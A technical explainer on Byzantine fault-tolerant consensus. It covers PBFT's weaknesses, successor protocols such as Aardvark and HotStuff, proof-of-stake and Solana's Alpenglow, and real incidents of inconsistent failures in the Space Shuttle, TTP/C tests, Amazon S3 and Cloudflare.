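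The 2002 tests used faster machines and heavier loads. BFS took 14% and 22% longer than the same file system without replication on the larger versions of the Andrew benchmark, and its throughput was 47% lower on a benchmark that imitates an internet provider's mail and news traffic. Going from four replicas to seven slowed one of the Andrew tests by only 3%. View changes took 0.6 milliseconds on an idle system and 7 on average when half the operations were writes. A separate program triggered these view changes by telling all the replicas to switch at about the same moment, so the times leave out how long backups wait for a bad primary before they act. That wait is likely to be far longer than the view change itself.

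### What a faulty client can do

The protocol puts no limit on the number of faulty clients. They cannot make correct replicas diverge, even by cooperating with a faulty replica, because correct replicas execute all requests in the same order. A faulty client can still send valid but harmful requests, such as one that overwrites a shared file with garbage. The defence is ordinary access control. Withdrawing a client's permissions is itself an ordered request, so it takes effect at the same point on every correct replica.

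A PBFT request can also be a complete operation, which helps guard against faulty clients. To create a file, for example, a file system has to give it an unused record number, and in PBFT the replicas choose that number as part of the operation. Some other replication schemes let clients only read and write single items, so a faulty client could give its new file the record of somebody else's file.

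PBFT does not keep data secret. Each replica holds the data in readable form to execute requests, so a single faulty replica can leak it.

A faulty client can also exploit the MACs by computing the tag for R0 correctly and spoiling the tags for the three backups. R0 accepts the request and gives it a number, but the backups cannot authenticate it. Castro and Liskov added a rule that lets a replica accept a request without a valid tag once f + 1 = 2 replicas have endorsed it, but here only R0 has endorsed it. No request executes under that number, and later requests cannot execute until a view change clears it. The client can then try the same with R1.

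### Performance attacks

A protocol can guarantee safety and liveness and still let an attacker slow the service, because liveness requires only that clients get their answers eventually. A faulty primary can order the first waiting request just before the backups' timers run out, then do the same with the next. If the timeout is 5 seconds, the service may handle only one request every 4.9 seconds, and the backups never have grounds to replace the primary. In *Prime*, Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009) noted that protocols open to such attacks are correct in the traditional sense but of limited use against an adversary, and proposed a correctness criterion that includes performance.

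Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, measured how bad this gets by testing PBFT and several later protocols with empty requests, which require no work from the service. The table shows their results in requests per second and comes from the slides for their talk, *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Failures*.

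| Protocol | No faults | One faulty client | Flood of client messages | Faulty primary | Faulty replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 62,000 | 0 | crash | 1,000 | 250 |
| Q/U | 24,000 | 0 | crash | no figure | 19,000 |
| Zyzzyva | 65,000 | 0 | crash | crash | 0 |

For Q/U, the faulty-client column shows the result of correct clients sending conflicting requests. The other zeros came from one client sending a carefully constructed series of requests. The protocol designs are not responsible for all of these failures. Clement and colleagues found that the implementations often mishandled rare cases, and a crash under a flood of messages is a defect in a program. But they blame the designs for having so many rare cases. Since PBFT, designers had followed Lampson's advice to make the normal case fast and require only some progress in the worst case. Each new optimization gave a faulty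 node another way to force the system onto a slow and poorly tested path.

### Aardvark

The Aardvark protocol keeps PBFT's phases but omits any optimization for fault-free runs that could lower performance when nodes are faulty. It differs from PBFT in three main ways.

- Clients sign their requests. Any two correct replicas then reach the same verdict on a request, which rules out the trick with spoiled tags. Replicas still use MACs among themselves. Checking signatures costs time, so each request also carries a MAC that lets a replica limit how many bad signatures a client can make it check.
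- Every pair of replicas has its own network cards and cable, and each replica keeps separate queues for clients and for every other replica. A node that floods the network cannot hold up messages between the others, and a replica can switch off the card on which the flood arrives.
- Replicas change primaries regularly. They slowly raise the throughput that they demand of the current primary and replace it when it falls short. A faulty primary must therefore either work fast or lose its post. Clement and colleagues argue that this is affordable because a view change costs about as much as ordering a request.

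In tests, Aardvark handled 38,667 requests per second both without faults and with the faulty client that had stopped PBFT, and at least 11,706 across a wide range of other injected faults. Its peak throughput was about 40% below that of the fastest protocol tested.

The throughput difference between PBFT and Aardvark shrinks when requests take time to execute. PBFT's 62,000 empty requests per second correspond to about 16 microseconds of ordering per request. If the service needs another 100 microseconds to execute each request, PBFT handles about 8,600 per second. Aardvark, which takes about 26 microseconds to order each request, handles about 7,900, or 8% fewer.

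The separate network connections are harder to scale. A replica needs one network card for each of its peers and one for the clients, so each replica needs four cards in a system of four replicas and 31 in a system of 31. Aardvark's performance guarantee applies only while messages between correct nodes arrive within a short bound. An attacker who can delay those messages can still stall Aardvark, as with any protocol that relies on timeouts.

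## How have later protocols cut the cost, and who runs them?

In PBFT's prepare and commit phases, each replica sends its votes to all the others, so the number of messages grows with the square of n. Some of this growth is unavoidable. Dolev and Reischuk proved in 1985 that every deterministic protocol for the generals' problem needs, in the worst case, a number of messages that grows with the square of f. Civit, Gilbert and others extended the result to every non-trivial agreement problem in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023).

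### Why each node must hear from many others

Suppose seven generals use a protocol designed for two traitors, in which a lieutenant who hears nothing retreats. Consider two runs.

- Lieutenant 6 is a traitor who acts as if no messages reach him. The loyal commander orders an attack, so Lieutenants 1 to 5 attack. Only the commander and Lieutenant 1 send Lieutenant 6 anything.
- Lieutenant 6 is loyal. The commander and Lieutenant 1 are traitors who follow the protocol except that they send Lieutenant 6 nothing.

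Lieutenants 2 to 5 see the same messages in both runs, so they attack in both. In the second run Lieutenant 6 hears nothing and retreats, which breaks agreement. The protocol could prevent this only by having more than two generals send him messages.

The general proof isolates about f/2 nodes at once and uses the remaining faults to silence every node that sends to one of them. Each isolated node must therefore receive at least f/2 messages from nodes outside the group, for a total of at least (f/2)². For f = 33, rounding f/2 up to 17 gives 17 × 17 = 289 messages.

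Lewis-Pye (2026), in *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication*, points out that this argument depends only on whether a node receives anything at all. Telling every node the outcome requires quadratic communication, but settling the outcome, so that only one decision remains possible, takes much less. With synchrony and somewhat fewer than a third of the nodes faulty, his protocol settles the outcome with communication proportional to n log n. A few correct nodes may end up with the wrong value, which one exchange among all the nodes, followed by a majority vote, corrects.

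The bound applies only to deterministic protocols. *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (2026) notes that randomized protocols can get close to linear cost on average if they are allowed to fail with a very small probability.

### HotStuff

PBFT needs the most communication when the primary fails, because the new primary must send every backup the certificates that other replicas reported. With 100 replicas, one pending request and signatures on all messages, the new primary may have to send each of the 99 backups 67 certificates of 67 signatures each, or about 4,500 signatures.

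Yin, Malkhi and colleagues (2018), in *HotStuff*, made replacing a leader (their word for the primary) as cheap as keeping one. They use threshold signatures, in which each replica has its own private key and any 2f + 1 partial signatures on a message combine into one. Everyone can check the result with a single public key. Replicas send their votes only to the leader, who combines them into a certificate and sends it to everyone. With four replicas, a view runs as follows:

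1. Prepare: the leader collects new-view messages from three replicas, each with the most recent prepare certificate its sender has seen. It proposes a request X that builds on the most recent of these, and the replicas vote.
2. Pre-commit: the leader combines three votes into a prepare certificate for X and sends it out. The replicas store it and vote again.
3. Commit: the leader combines these votes into another certificate. A replica that receives it locks X and votes a third time.
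4. Decide: the leader combines the third set of votes and sends out the result, and the replicas execute X.

The lock protects a decision as it does in Dwork and colleagues' protocol. A replica that has locked X rejects a conflicting proposal unless the proposal carries a certificate more recent than the lock.

The pre-commit phase prevents a stall. Without it, replicas would lock X as soon as they saw its prepare certificate. Suppose only R3 receives that certificate before the view ends. The next leader hears from R0, R1 and R2, which have not seen the certificate, and proposes Y. R3 is locked on X, so it does not vote for Y. R0 is faulty and withholds its vote until R1 and R2 have timed out and moved to the next view. The leader then has three votes for Y and gets one more replica to lock it. The same thing can happen in every later view.

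With the extra phase, a replica locks X only after three replicas, at least two of them correct, have stored the prepare certificate. The next leader receives messages from three of the four replicas, so at least one message comes from those two. It then builds on X, and R3 can vote for the proposal.

Tendermint and Casper, two protocols designed for blockchains, keep two phases but make a new leader wait long enough to hear from every correct replica, so changing leaders takes as long as the assumed maximum delay, even on a fast network. HotStuff's leader, by contrast, continues after the first n − f replies.

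In exchange, HotStuff takes more steps per decision. Its chained version changes leader with every proposal and keeps throughput up by using each round of votes for several proposals. A vote on the newest proposal also counts as the pre-commit vote for the one before it and the commit vote for the one before that.

HotStuff's linear communication per leader does not contradict the quadratic lower bound, because a replica receives messages only from the leader and up to f leaders in a row may be faulty. Yin and colleagues' count also assumes that the correct replicas are already in the same view. *Byzantine Consensus is Θ(n^2)* (2022) reports that no earlier partially synchronous protocol had matched the quadratic bound in the worst case, and shows that one can.

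In Yin and colleagues' tests with over 100 replicas, HotStuff's throughput and latency were comparable to those of BFT-SMaRt, a mature system based on PBFT. HotStuff's main advantage was in replacing leaders, a step in which BFT-SMaRt's communication grew with the square of the number of replicas.

### Fewer steps with more nodes

A protocol can also decide after one round of votes if it tolerates fewer faults. *Beyond the Whitepaper* (Wong, Kolegov and Mikushin, 2024) puts the requirement at 5f − 1 nodes for agreement in two rounds, a proposal and a vote.

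To tolerate one fault, this takes four nodes. Suppose R0 is a faulty leader that proposes X to R1 and R2 but Y to R3. R1 receives votes for X from R0 and R2, adds its own, and decides X. A new leader then collects reports from R0, R2 and R3. R0 now reports a vote for Y, so Y appears to have two votes to X's one. But the reports from R2 and R3 contain conflicting proposals signed by R0, which proves that R0 is faulty. The new leader discards R0's report, waits for R1's, and finds a majority for X.

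With 5f − 1 nodes, this rule always recovers a value that a correct node has decided. The number of extra nodes grows with f. Tolerating two faults takes nine nodes instead of seven, and tolerating 33 takes 164 instead of 100.

The table shows the number of messages that replicas exchange to reach one decision when there are no faults, excluding the client's messages. The HotStuff figures include the new-view messages, and in the two-round protocol every replica sends its vote to all the others.

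| | PBFT | HotStuff | Two-round protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, n = 4 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Messages, n = 100 | 19,800 | 792 | 9,900 |
| Message steps | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Faults tolerated, n = 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faults tolerated, n = 100 | 33 | 33 | 20 |

With 100 replicas, HotStuff sends 25 times fewer messages than PBFT, but with four it sends no fewer and takes longer. On a worldwide network, where one step can take over 100 milliseconds, the number of steps may matter more than the number of messages.

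*Towards Fast and Adaptive Byzantine State Machine Replication for Planetary-Scale Systems* (Berger, 2024) describes FlashConsensus, a protocol designed to decide quickly without giving up fault tolerance. It uses smaller quorums while few replicas seem likely to fail, and has a second mode for when more of them do. In simulations with 51 replicas around the world, it completed operations in under 0.4 seconds, half the time a PBFT-like protocol took.

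### Spreading data through a graph of blocks

The message counts don't reflect the size of the messages. If a leader proposes a 1-megabyte batch of requests to 99 other replicas, it sends 99 megabytes while the others send almost nothing. Narwhal, a protocol for distributing requests, shares this work among all the replicas.

In Narwhal, every replica sends out its own blocks of requests, and the others acknowledge them. Lewis-Pye explains that f + 1 acknowledgements form an availability certificate, because at least one comes from a correct replica that can supply the block to any replica that lacks it. The replicas can then run consensus on the short certificates instead of the blocks.

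Each block also refers to earlier ones, so the blocks form a graph. Bullshark and similar protocols agree on one block at a time, and every replica then goes through the earlier blocks linked to that block in the same fixed order. A single decision can thus order many requests. The total data sent does not fall, but no single leader has to send all of it.

The drawback is that several replicas may include the same request in their blocks. Wong and colleagues warn that the application must execute each request only once, and that an attacker can fill the graph with duplicates. They consider the defences against this attack vague and understudied.

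### Voting by stake

PBFT assumes a fixed list of replicas with one vote each. That assumption fails if anyone can join, because one person can register many nodes. With 100 honest nodes, an attacker who registers 50 more controls a third of the votes, and PBFT is safe only if attackers control less than a third. Preventing this kind of takeover is called Sybil resistance. Bitcoin achieves it by making participants use computing power, while proof-of-stake blockchains make them lock up tokens, called their stake.

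In a proof-of-stake system, a validator (a node that votes) has votes in proportion to its stake. A quorum is a group with more than two thirds of the total stake, and the system tolerates faulty validators as long as they hold less than a third, however many of them there are. Splitting a stake among a thousand accounts gains no votes. But if four validators hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the stake, the largest can halt the system alone, because the other three have only 60%.

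Ethereum, which uses Casper, and Tendermint-based blockchains such as those in the Cosmos network also take away some of a validator's stake if it provably breaks certain rules, a penalty called slashing. If two conflicting blocks each have votes from more than two thirds of the stake, validators with more than a third of the stake must have signed both, and their signatures are the evidence. Wong and colleagues knew of no verifiable attack by more than f validators, and every slashing they knew of resulted from an operator's mistake, such as running outdated software or moving a node to a new machine incorrectly.

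### Solana's Alpenglow

Solana, another proof-of-stake blockchain, recently accepted a lower fault limit in exchange for speed. Its validators switched to a new protocol, Alpenglow, on 21 October 2026, according to The Block's *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026). Anza, which develops Solana's core software, says the change cuts the time until a transaction is final from 12.8 seconds to about 150 milliseconds. CoinGape's *Solana’s Alpenglow Goes Live* (2026) puts Ethereum's time at around 13 minutes.

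Validators used to send their votes as ordinary transactions. They now exchange votes directly and combine them into certificates, much as in HotStuff. Helius' *Alpenglow* describes two paths that run side by side:

- If validators with at least 80% of the stake approve a block in the first round, it is final.
- If at least 60% approve it, a second round starts, and the block is final once 60% approve it there too.

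Alpenglow's 60% threshold rules out conflicting final blocks only if Byzantine validators hold less than 20% of the stake, because two groups with 60% each may share only 20%. The slower path can continue with up to 40% of the stake silent, so the network could survive nearly 20% Byzantine stake and another 20% that has crashed. PBFT's rule, applied to stake, tolerates almost 33% faulty stake in total, all of which may be Byzantine.

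An incident from before the switch shows why tolerating extra crashes is useful. CoinTurk's *Solana ağı 1000 gündür kesinti yaşamadan çalışmayı sürdürdü* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a routing fault at an infrastructure provider took validators with about 29% of the stake offline, but Solana kept producing blocks. Under Alpenglow, the remaining 71% would be too little for the fast path but enough for the slower one.

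The 150-millisecond figure has not yet been confirmed under real load. Crypto Valley Journal's *Solana Alpenglow upgrade to cut finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026) notes that Solana calls it an expectation. CoinGape reports that developers wiped and restarted the test network six times and rolled back one failed migration. The migration excluded Firedancer, an independently written version of the validator software, so validators running it had to switch temporarily to programs based on Anza's. Rotor, a planned component that will change how validators distribute blocks, has no release date.

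### What auditors find in real implementations

Wong and colleagues have built and audited many Byzantine fault-tolerant systems, and most of those they audited differed considerably from the published protocols. Papers leave out details that programmers have to invent, and many bugs arise in those details.

Stake-weighted voting is one source of bugs. One implementation relied on the fact that a certificate of exactly 4f + 1 votes can contain at most one group of 2f + 1 votes for the same value, since two such groups need 4f + 2. But weighted votes rarely add up to exactly 4f + 1, and a certificate with slightly more weight could contain two groups, which could stall the protocol.

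Most papers assume a fixed set of validators, but real validators join and leave, which causes other problems. A validator that has left and sold its tokens still has its old keys but no longer has a stake to lose. An attacker who collects enough old keys can sign a false history and show it to a new node that is catching up. Operators usually guard against this by comparing a new node's state with that of other nodes.

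Several bugs affect liveness:

- A node that falls behind may start catching up before it has checked the signatures on the message that prompted it, so a malicious peer can waste its time with false claims.
- Timeouts should be short if the leader is faulty but long if the network is slow, and a node often cannot tell which is the case. Chained protocols are more exposed, because they often need several good leaders in a row.
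- If the choice of leader depends on the previous block, whoever proposes that block may be able to adjust it so as to be chosen again.

Some published designs also contain errors. Yin and colleagues note that researchers later found a way to violate safety in Zyzzyva, one of the fast successors to PBFT. Berger found a flaw in an optimization that lets PBFT and BFT-SMaRt answer read requests without ordering them. With four replicas, a client needs 2f + 1 = 3 matching replies to such a read. A faulty primary can keep one correct replica out of date and then stay silent, which leaves the client with only two matching replies. As part of Berger's solution, replicas forward their decisions to one another.

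### Why most data centres use crash-tolerant protocols

Companies that replicate data within their own data centres mostly use crash-tolerant protocols such as Paxos and Raft, which need only 2f + 1 replicas, compared with PBFT's 3f + 1. Yin and colleagues note that a stable Paxos leader needs one round trip per decision and a number of messages proportional to n, while PBFT needs two round trips and a number proportional to n². With three replicas, a Paxos leader can send a proposal, collect the votes and announce the result in six messages, whereas PBFT needs 24 messages with four replicas.

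Castro and Liskov's measurements suggest that this overhead can be modest, so common administration may be the stronger reason. If one company runs all four replicas, they probably have the same software and administrators. A stolen administrator's password may then give an intruder control of all four, and a bug in the shared software may affect all four, and PBFT with four replicas doesn't protect against either.

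Byzantine fault tolerance is easier to justify when the replicas belong to organizations that don't fully trust one another. Berger notes that developers have adapted Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain platform, to use BFT-SMaRt for ordering transactions.

Checksums also make the crash model more realistic. A checksum is a short number that the sender computes from the data and the receiver recomputes. Random damage to a message has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of leaving a 32-bit checksum valid. If the check fails, the receiver discards the message, which turns the damage into an omission that crash-tolerant protocols can handle by resending. Replicas can likewise treat a damaged file as missing and copy it from another replica. But if a faulty processor computes a wrong value and then the checksum for it, the check passes and the wrong value spreads.

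## Do machines fail this way when nobody is attacking?

Machines have equivocated with no attacker involved, for example in a Space Shuttle on the launch pad and in laboratory tests of a network designed for cars. Even when a node sends a single message on a shared wire, two healthy receivers can read the same voltage differently.

### How one signal becomes two messages

Suppose a circuit's specification counts any voltage below 0.8 volts as 0 and any voltage above 2.0 volts as 1. A healthy transmitter stays well outside the gap between them, but a damaged one might put out 1.5 volts. Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, calls this a logical "1/2" in the slides *Murphy Was an Optimist*. A receiver still has to output 0 or 1, so it compares the voltage with its own threshold, which lies somewhere in the gap. A receiver with a threshold of 1.4 volts reads a 1, while one with a threshold of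 1.6 volts reads a 0, and both meet their specification. Even receivers of the same type can have different thresholds, because the threshold varies with manufacturing tolerances, temperature, supply voltage and the fields from nearby signals.

The same thing can happen with timing. A receiver accepts a message only if it arrives within a window measured on the receiver's own clock, so a node with a fast clock may accept a message sent slightly too early while a node with a slow clock rejects it. Engineers call this a slightly-off-specification fault.

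Such borderline signals may be less rare than they seem. Driscoll points out that many parts fail gradually instead of simply going dead, and a part that drifts out of specification has to pass through the borderline region on the way. In his example, a chip's insulation breaks down and a block of filler metal becomes connected to a signal wire. The metal acts as a capacitor and slows the signal's edges, and the chip may then fail only at certain temperatures or voltages.

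Driscoll and his co-authors define a Byzantine fault as "any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers". Computer scientists usually define a Byzantine node as one that may do anything. A node that sends everyone the same wrong value is Byzantine by the usual definition but not by Driscoll's. A node whose messages reach only some of its peers is Byzantine by Driscoll's definition, but is usually classed as having an omission fault, which is less severe.

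### Why a checksum may not help

Suppose a message has three data bits and a parity bit, which the sender sets so that the total number of 1s is even. The sender transmits 111 with parity bit 1, but the last data bit and the parity bit are both marginal, so a receiver could read either one as 0 or 1. Receiver A reads both as 1 and gets 111 with parity bit 1, which has four 1s. Receiver B reads both as 0 and gets 110 with parity bit 0, which has two. Both totals are even, so both messages pass the parity check even though the receivers hold different data.

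Most networks use a much stronger checksum, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC). According to *"Schrodinger's Probability" for Error-Checking Codes* (2009), Driscoll and colleagues were the first to describe how it can fail in the same way, and they named the result a Schrödinger CRC. For both receivers to accept the message, the pattern of bits on which they differ must itself pass the check. Any two marginal bits can defeat a parity bit, but a good CRC fails this way only if several particular bits are all marginal, which is far less likely but still possible.

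More often, the check passes at A and fails at B, so B discards the message. A then acts on data that B doesn't have. The checksum keeps B from using a wrong value, but the two nodes are in different states, and neither can tell from its own check what the other received.

A digital signature has the same weakness, because it travels as bits on the same wire. *The real Byzantine Generals* (2004), by Driscoll and four colleagues, concludes that cryptography is not a useful solution in actual systems, and that most solutions need a "Byzantine filter", a circuit that turns a Byzantine signal into an ordinary one. This seems right for a signature used on its own, but in signed protocols such as SM(m) the lieutenants also relay what they received. Relaying can filter the signal if a node reads the marginal bit as 1 and sends all its peers a new, full-strength 1, but not if it only forwards the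 marginal voltage.

### Heavy ions and a network for cars

TTP/C is a communication protocol for cars in which computers replace mechanical links, such as the one between the pedal and the brakes. Nodes share a pair of redundant channels and transmit in fixed time slots. The protocol also keeps a membership list, which shows every node which others are working. NASA's *Test Stories*, a collection of real failures, describes an experiment in which researchers exposed one TTP/C controller chip to heavy ions from a radioactive source, flipping bits at random in the chip's registers and memory.

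Over many thousands of runs, the whole system failed several times. Most often, the ions had corrupted the registers that keep time, so the chip sent its messages slightly too early or too late. Suppose a cluster has five nodes, N1 to N5, and N1 is the irradiated one. N1 transmits slightly early. N2 and N3 accept the message because their clocks run slightly fast, while N4 and N5 reject it. The membership rules then stop nodes that disagree about the message from communicating, which separates N1, N2 and N3 from N4 and N5.

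After a split, TTP/C requires any node that detects it is in the minority to stop before it next transmits. Here that rule shuts down two healthy nodes and leaves the faulty one running. If N1's timing stays wrong, its next early message may separate N2 from N3. In several runs the faulty chip kept dividing the remaining nodes until the system failed.

*Heavy-ion Fault Injection in the Time-triggered Communication Protocol* (Sivencrona, Johannessen and colleagues, 2003) reports such inconsistencies in clusters of four and five nodes, with only one node irradiated. Four nodes are enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault, so the number of nodes was not the problem. NASA notes that TTP/C's clock synchronization could tolerate a Byzantine timing fault, but it depended on the membership service, which could not. Having 3f + 1 nodes helps only if every part of the protocol that matters uses them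 properly.

Later versions of the chip added parity checks and moved the chip's internal program to read-only memory. Another solution is to change the wiring. In *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues, 2003), the nodes connect through a central star coupler, which isolates a faulty node from the others. The same experiments caused errors to spread on the shared bus but not in this layout. The result depends on the coupler, and NASA warns that such a guardian must fail only in detectable ways, which engineers have to show by exhaustive testing. Bombarding a chip with ions produces faults far more often than normal use does, so the experiments show what can happen but not how often.

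### Four healthy computers and a cracked diode

The Space Shuttle had four general-purpose computers (GPCs) that ran the same software and compared their results. They received data through units called multiplexer-demultiplexers (MDMs), each of which sent its messages to all four computers over a shared data bus.

On 13 May 2008, technicians were loading fuel into the space shuttle Discovery for mission STS-124. The table, based on the accounts of NASA and Bergin (2008) in *STS-124*, shows how the computers stopped agreeing with each other.

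| Event | Computers still in agreement |
|---|---|
| Before the fault | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| GPC 4 receives erroneous data, and the others vote it out | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Three seconds later, the same happens to GPC 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Engineers power down GPCs 2 and 4 and query the suspect MDM | none, because GPC 3 splits from GPC 1 |

None of the four computers was faulty. Engineers replaced the MDM within days, before they knew why it had failed. NASASpaceflight's *STS-126* (2008) later reported the cause as a failed diode in the MDM's serial interface. A crack across the path of the current had turned the diode into a capacitor. According to Driscoll, the bits in each message then grew stronger along the curve of a charging capacitor, so whether a computer could read the first bits depended on its detection threshold. GPC 4 was probably the least sensitive. As the crack widened, the signal weakened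 further and GPC 2 lost it too. The bad messages repeated 25 times a second.

NASA says that four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, and that the shuttle's software for detecting and isolating faults was to blame. The algorithm OM(1) shows how they could have done it. Treat the MDM as the commander and the four computers as lieutenants. Each computer tells the others what it received, and all of them apply the same rule to the resulting list. Suppose the MDM sends a reading of 40:

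- If only GPC 4 misses the message, every computer holds the list 40, 40, 40 and "nothing". They all use 40, including GPC 4.
- If GPC 2 misses it too, every computer holds two 40s and two "nothings". There is no majority, so they all fall back on the same default, such as ignoring that MDM.

In the second case the computers lose a reading but stay in agreement. The shuttle's software instead compared the computers and removed any that differed, so a fault outside the computers led it to remove healthy ones. Driscoll calls this a "murder mechanism" and argues that without Byzantine fault tolerance no amount of redundancy is enough. More computers on the same bus would only have added more thresholds and more possible factions. He considers it safer for a unit to shut itself down. The Boeing 777's information management system does this with self-checking pairs, in which two processors compare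 their results and the pair stops if they differ.

The shuttle programme had seen this kind of fault before. In a laboratory more than 25 years before Driscoll gave his talk, a technician fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data bus. Signals reflected off them and formed a standing wave, which is strong at some points along the wire and weak at others. Two of the four computers happened to be connected at strong points and two at weak ones, so they split 2–2 and voting could not settle the disagreement. By 2008 the programme had a name for this class of fault, "non-universal I/O error", and special software to deal with it, but the software had not been designed correctly for Byzantine faults.

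### Disagreement with no broken part

Replicas can disagree even when nothing is faulty. In a common way to combine three sensors, which NASA gives as an example, a controller sets to zero any reading that differs too much from the value it last used, then uses the middle of the three.

Suppose the limit is 1.0, and sensors X and Z read a steady 10.95 and 9.05, while sensor Y fluctuates between 9.9 and 10.1. Two controllers read the sensors at slightly different moments.

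- Controller P last used 10.1 from Y. Z differs from this by 1.05, so P ignores Z. Its readings are now 10.95, 10.1 and 0, and it uses 10.1.
- Controller Q last used 9.9 from Y. X differs from this by 1.05, so Q ignores X. Its readings are now 0, 9.9 and 9.05, and it uses 9.05.

The two controllers now use different values, and each has ignored a healthy sensor. The split can persist because each controller checks new readings against its own last value. This is Schneider's sensor problem, made worse by a rule that can make a small difference last. The remedy is again to give every controller the same readings.

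### One bit in Amazon's storage service

Amazon S3 stores files for other companies. Its servers use gossip to keep track of which servers are working. When one server contacts another about a customer's request, the two first exchange information about the state of the system. AWS's *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008) explains that on 20 July 2008, a handful of these messages had a single bit corrupted. The messages were still intelligible, but the information in them was false. Servers accepted it and passed it on, until a large number of them were spending almost all their time gossiping and could process few requests.

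Error rates began to climb at 8:40 a.m. Pacific time. Engineers took about an hour to trace the trouble to communication between servers, then shut down all that communication, erased the shared system state, and restarted the service. The US location returned to normal at 4:58 p.m., more than eight hours after the errors began. A similar failure had brought down the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in 1980.

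AWS already used MD5 checksums to protect customers' files, but not this part of the state messages. It responded by adding checksums there, adding tools to restore the whole system faster, and reducing the amount of gossip. Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud* suggests that messages should carry as little information as possible, because anything extra can spread corruption. It also describes a supposedly fault-tolerant system whose backup copied a corrupted data structure from the main machine and then crashed for the same reason.

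The corrupted messages did harm without equivocation. The servers that spread them were following their protocol, which accepted what any one server reported. A checksum would have stopped the messages if the damage happened after the sender computed it, but not if the bits had already flipped in the server's memory. AWS did not report where they flipped. Accepting a report only when f + 1 other servers confirm it would cover both cases, but would require many more messages.

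Where data is checked also matters. Miller (2008), in *Amazon S3 Issues*, reports that a month before the July outage, a single faulty load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers, had been corrupting data intermittently for a day and a half. Customers who used MD5 to verify their files discovered the problem. Checks on each link can miss this kind of damage. *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* explains that a network switch can corrupt a message in its own memory and then attach a new, valid checksum for the next link. It recommends a strong end-to-end checksum, which protects the data from the original sender to the final receiver.

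### A half-failed switch at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, keeps important settings in etcd. This store runs on several servers and keeps them consistent using Raft, a crash-tolerant protocol with an elected leader. Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* describes how, on 2 November 2020, one of the company's network switches stopped forwarding some of the traffic it received. Its partner would have taken over if it had failed completely, but it kept running and cut only the connection between node 1 and node 3, the leader. Node 2 could still reach both.

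Node 1 received no messages from the leader, so it called an election and voted for itself. Node 2 could still reach node 3 and voted for node 3. The vote tied, and node 1 called another election. Nobody can write to the store during an election, so the store was effectively read-only until the switch recovered by itself six minutes later.

Most of the damage came afterwards. The software that manages Cloudflare's databases used etcd to check which main databases were healthy. When it could no longer check, it promoted replacements for two of them. A bug then forced the system to rebuild all the copies of those two databases from scratch. One of the two databases handled logins and could not keep up without its copies. For six hours and 33 minutes, Cloudflare's dashboard was up to 80 times slower than normal, and at times only 75% of requests to its programming interface succeeded.

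Lianza and Snook called this a Byzantine fault because the nodes had conflicting views of the system. They later added a postscript saying that other specialists considered it an omission fault, which protocols can tolerate without Byzantine methods. The disagreement is over the definition of a Byzantine fault. The switch presented different symptoms to different nodes, as Driscoll's definition requires, but no node sent or received a false message.

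The specialists' classification is more useful for choosing a remedy. Two of the three servers could still talk to each other, so a majority was available and the store did not need to stop. An extension to Raft handles this situation by making a node hold a trial vote before it calls an election. The other nodes refuse their support while they still hear from the leader, so node 2 would have refused and node 3 would have remained leader. PBFT with four replicas would also have coped, since one replica cannot force a view change, but it would have needed another server and more messages.

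### Processors that compute wrong answers

In 2021, engineers at Google and Meta reported that some processors in their data centres compute wrong results without crashing or signalling an error, and engineers at Alibaba reported the same in 2023. This is called silent data corruption. A faulty processor may be wrong only for certain instructions or inputs, so it can pass routine tests and stay in use for a long time.

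A checksum doesn't help if the faulty processor computes it from the wrong result. Another processor has to repeat the calculation to catch the error, and correcting it takes a vote among at least three processors.

Clusters that train AI models are a difficult case, because thousands of processors typically work on a single calculation and combine their results after every step. Suppose 1,000 processors each contribute a number close to 0.01, except for one that contributes 1,000 because a bit has flipped. The average is then about 1.01 instead of 0.01. Every processor receives this same wrong average, so they all agree, and the next step starts from it. Repeating every calculation would catch the error but double the computing needed.

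### Which defence would have worked

The table compares two defences, an end-to-end checksum and a protocol in which 3f + 1 nodes compare what they received before acting on it. The verdicts on the shuttle and the TTP/C tests are based on NASA's analysis, and the others follow from how each fault spread.

| Case | End-to-end checksum alone | Agreement among 3f + 1 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| TTP/C tests | No, the timing was wrong, not the content | Yes, if it covers the membership list |
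| Shuttle, STS-124 | No, some computers would accept a message that others reject | Yes, the four computers were enough |
| Amazon S3, July 2008 | Yes, unless the bit flipped before the sender computed the checksum | Yes, if servers need f + 1 matching reports |
| Cloudflare, 2020 | No, messages were missing, not damaged | Yes, but a better crash-tolerant protocol would do |
| Wrong computation | No, if the faulty processor computes the checksum | Yes, if the replicas run on separate processors |

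The crash model, which assumes that nodes either work or stop, is too weak for systems like these, because a protocol that relied on it would be unsafe or get stuck in all of these cases. But only the shuttle and the TTP/C tests clearly needed nodes to compare what they had received, and both involved a shared bus on which a single bad signal reached every node at once. Amazon's outage called for a checksum in the right place, and Cloudflare's for a crash-tolerant protocol that handles missing messages.

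The cases also do not show the full range of behaviour that the Byzantine model allows. Each began with one faulty component, and nothing suggests that two faulty nodes supported each other's false reports or timed their messages to do the most harm. Sivencrona and colleagues attribute the failures they saw to values or timing that looked different to different nodes, as well as to arbitrary failures of a single node. This evidence justifies designing for one node that sends different information to different peers, but collusion among several nodes remains an assumption about attackers.

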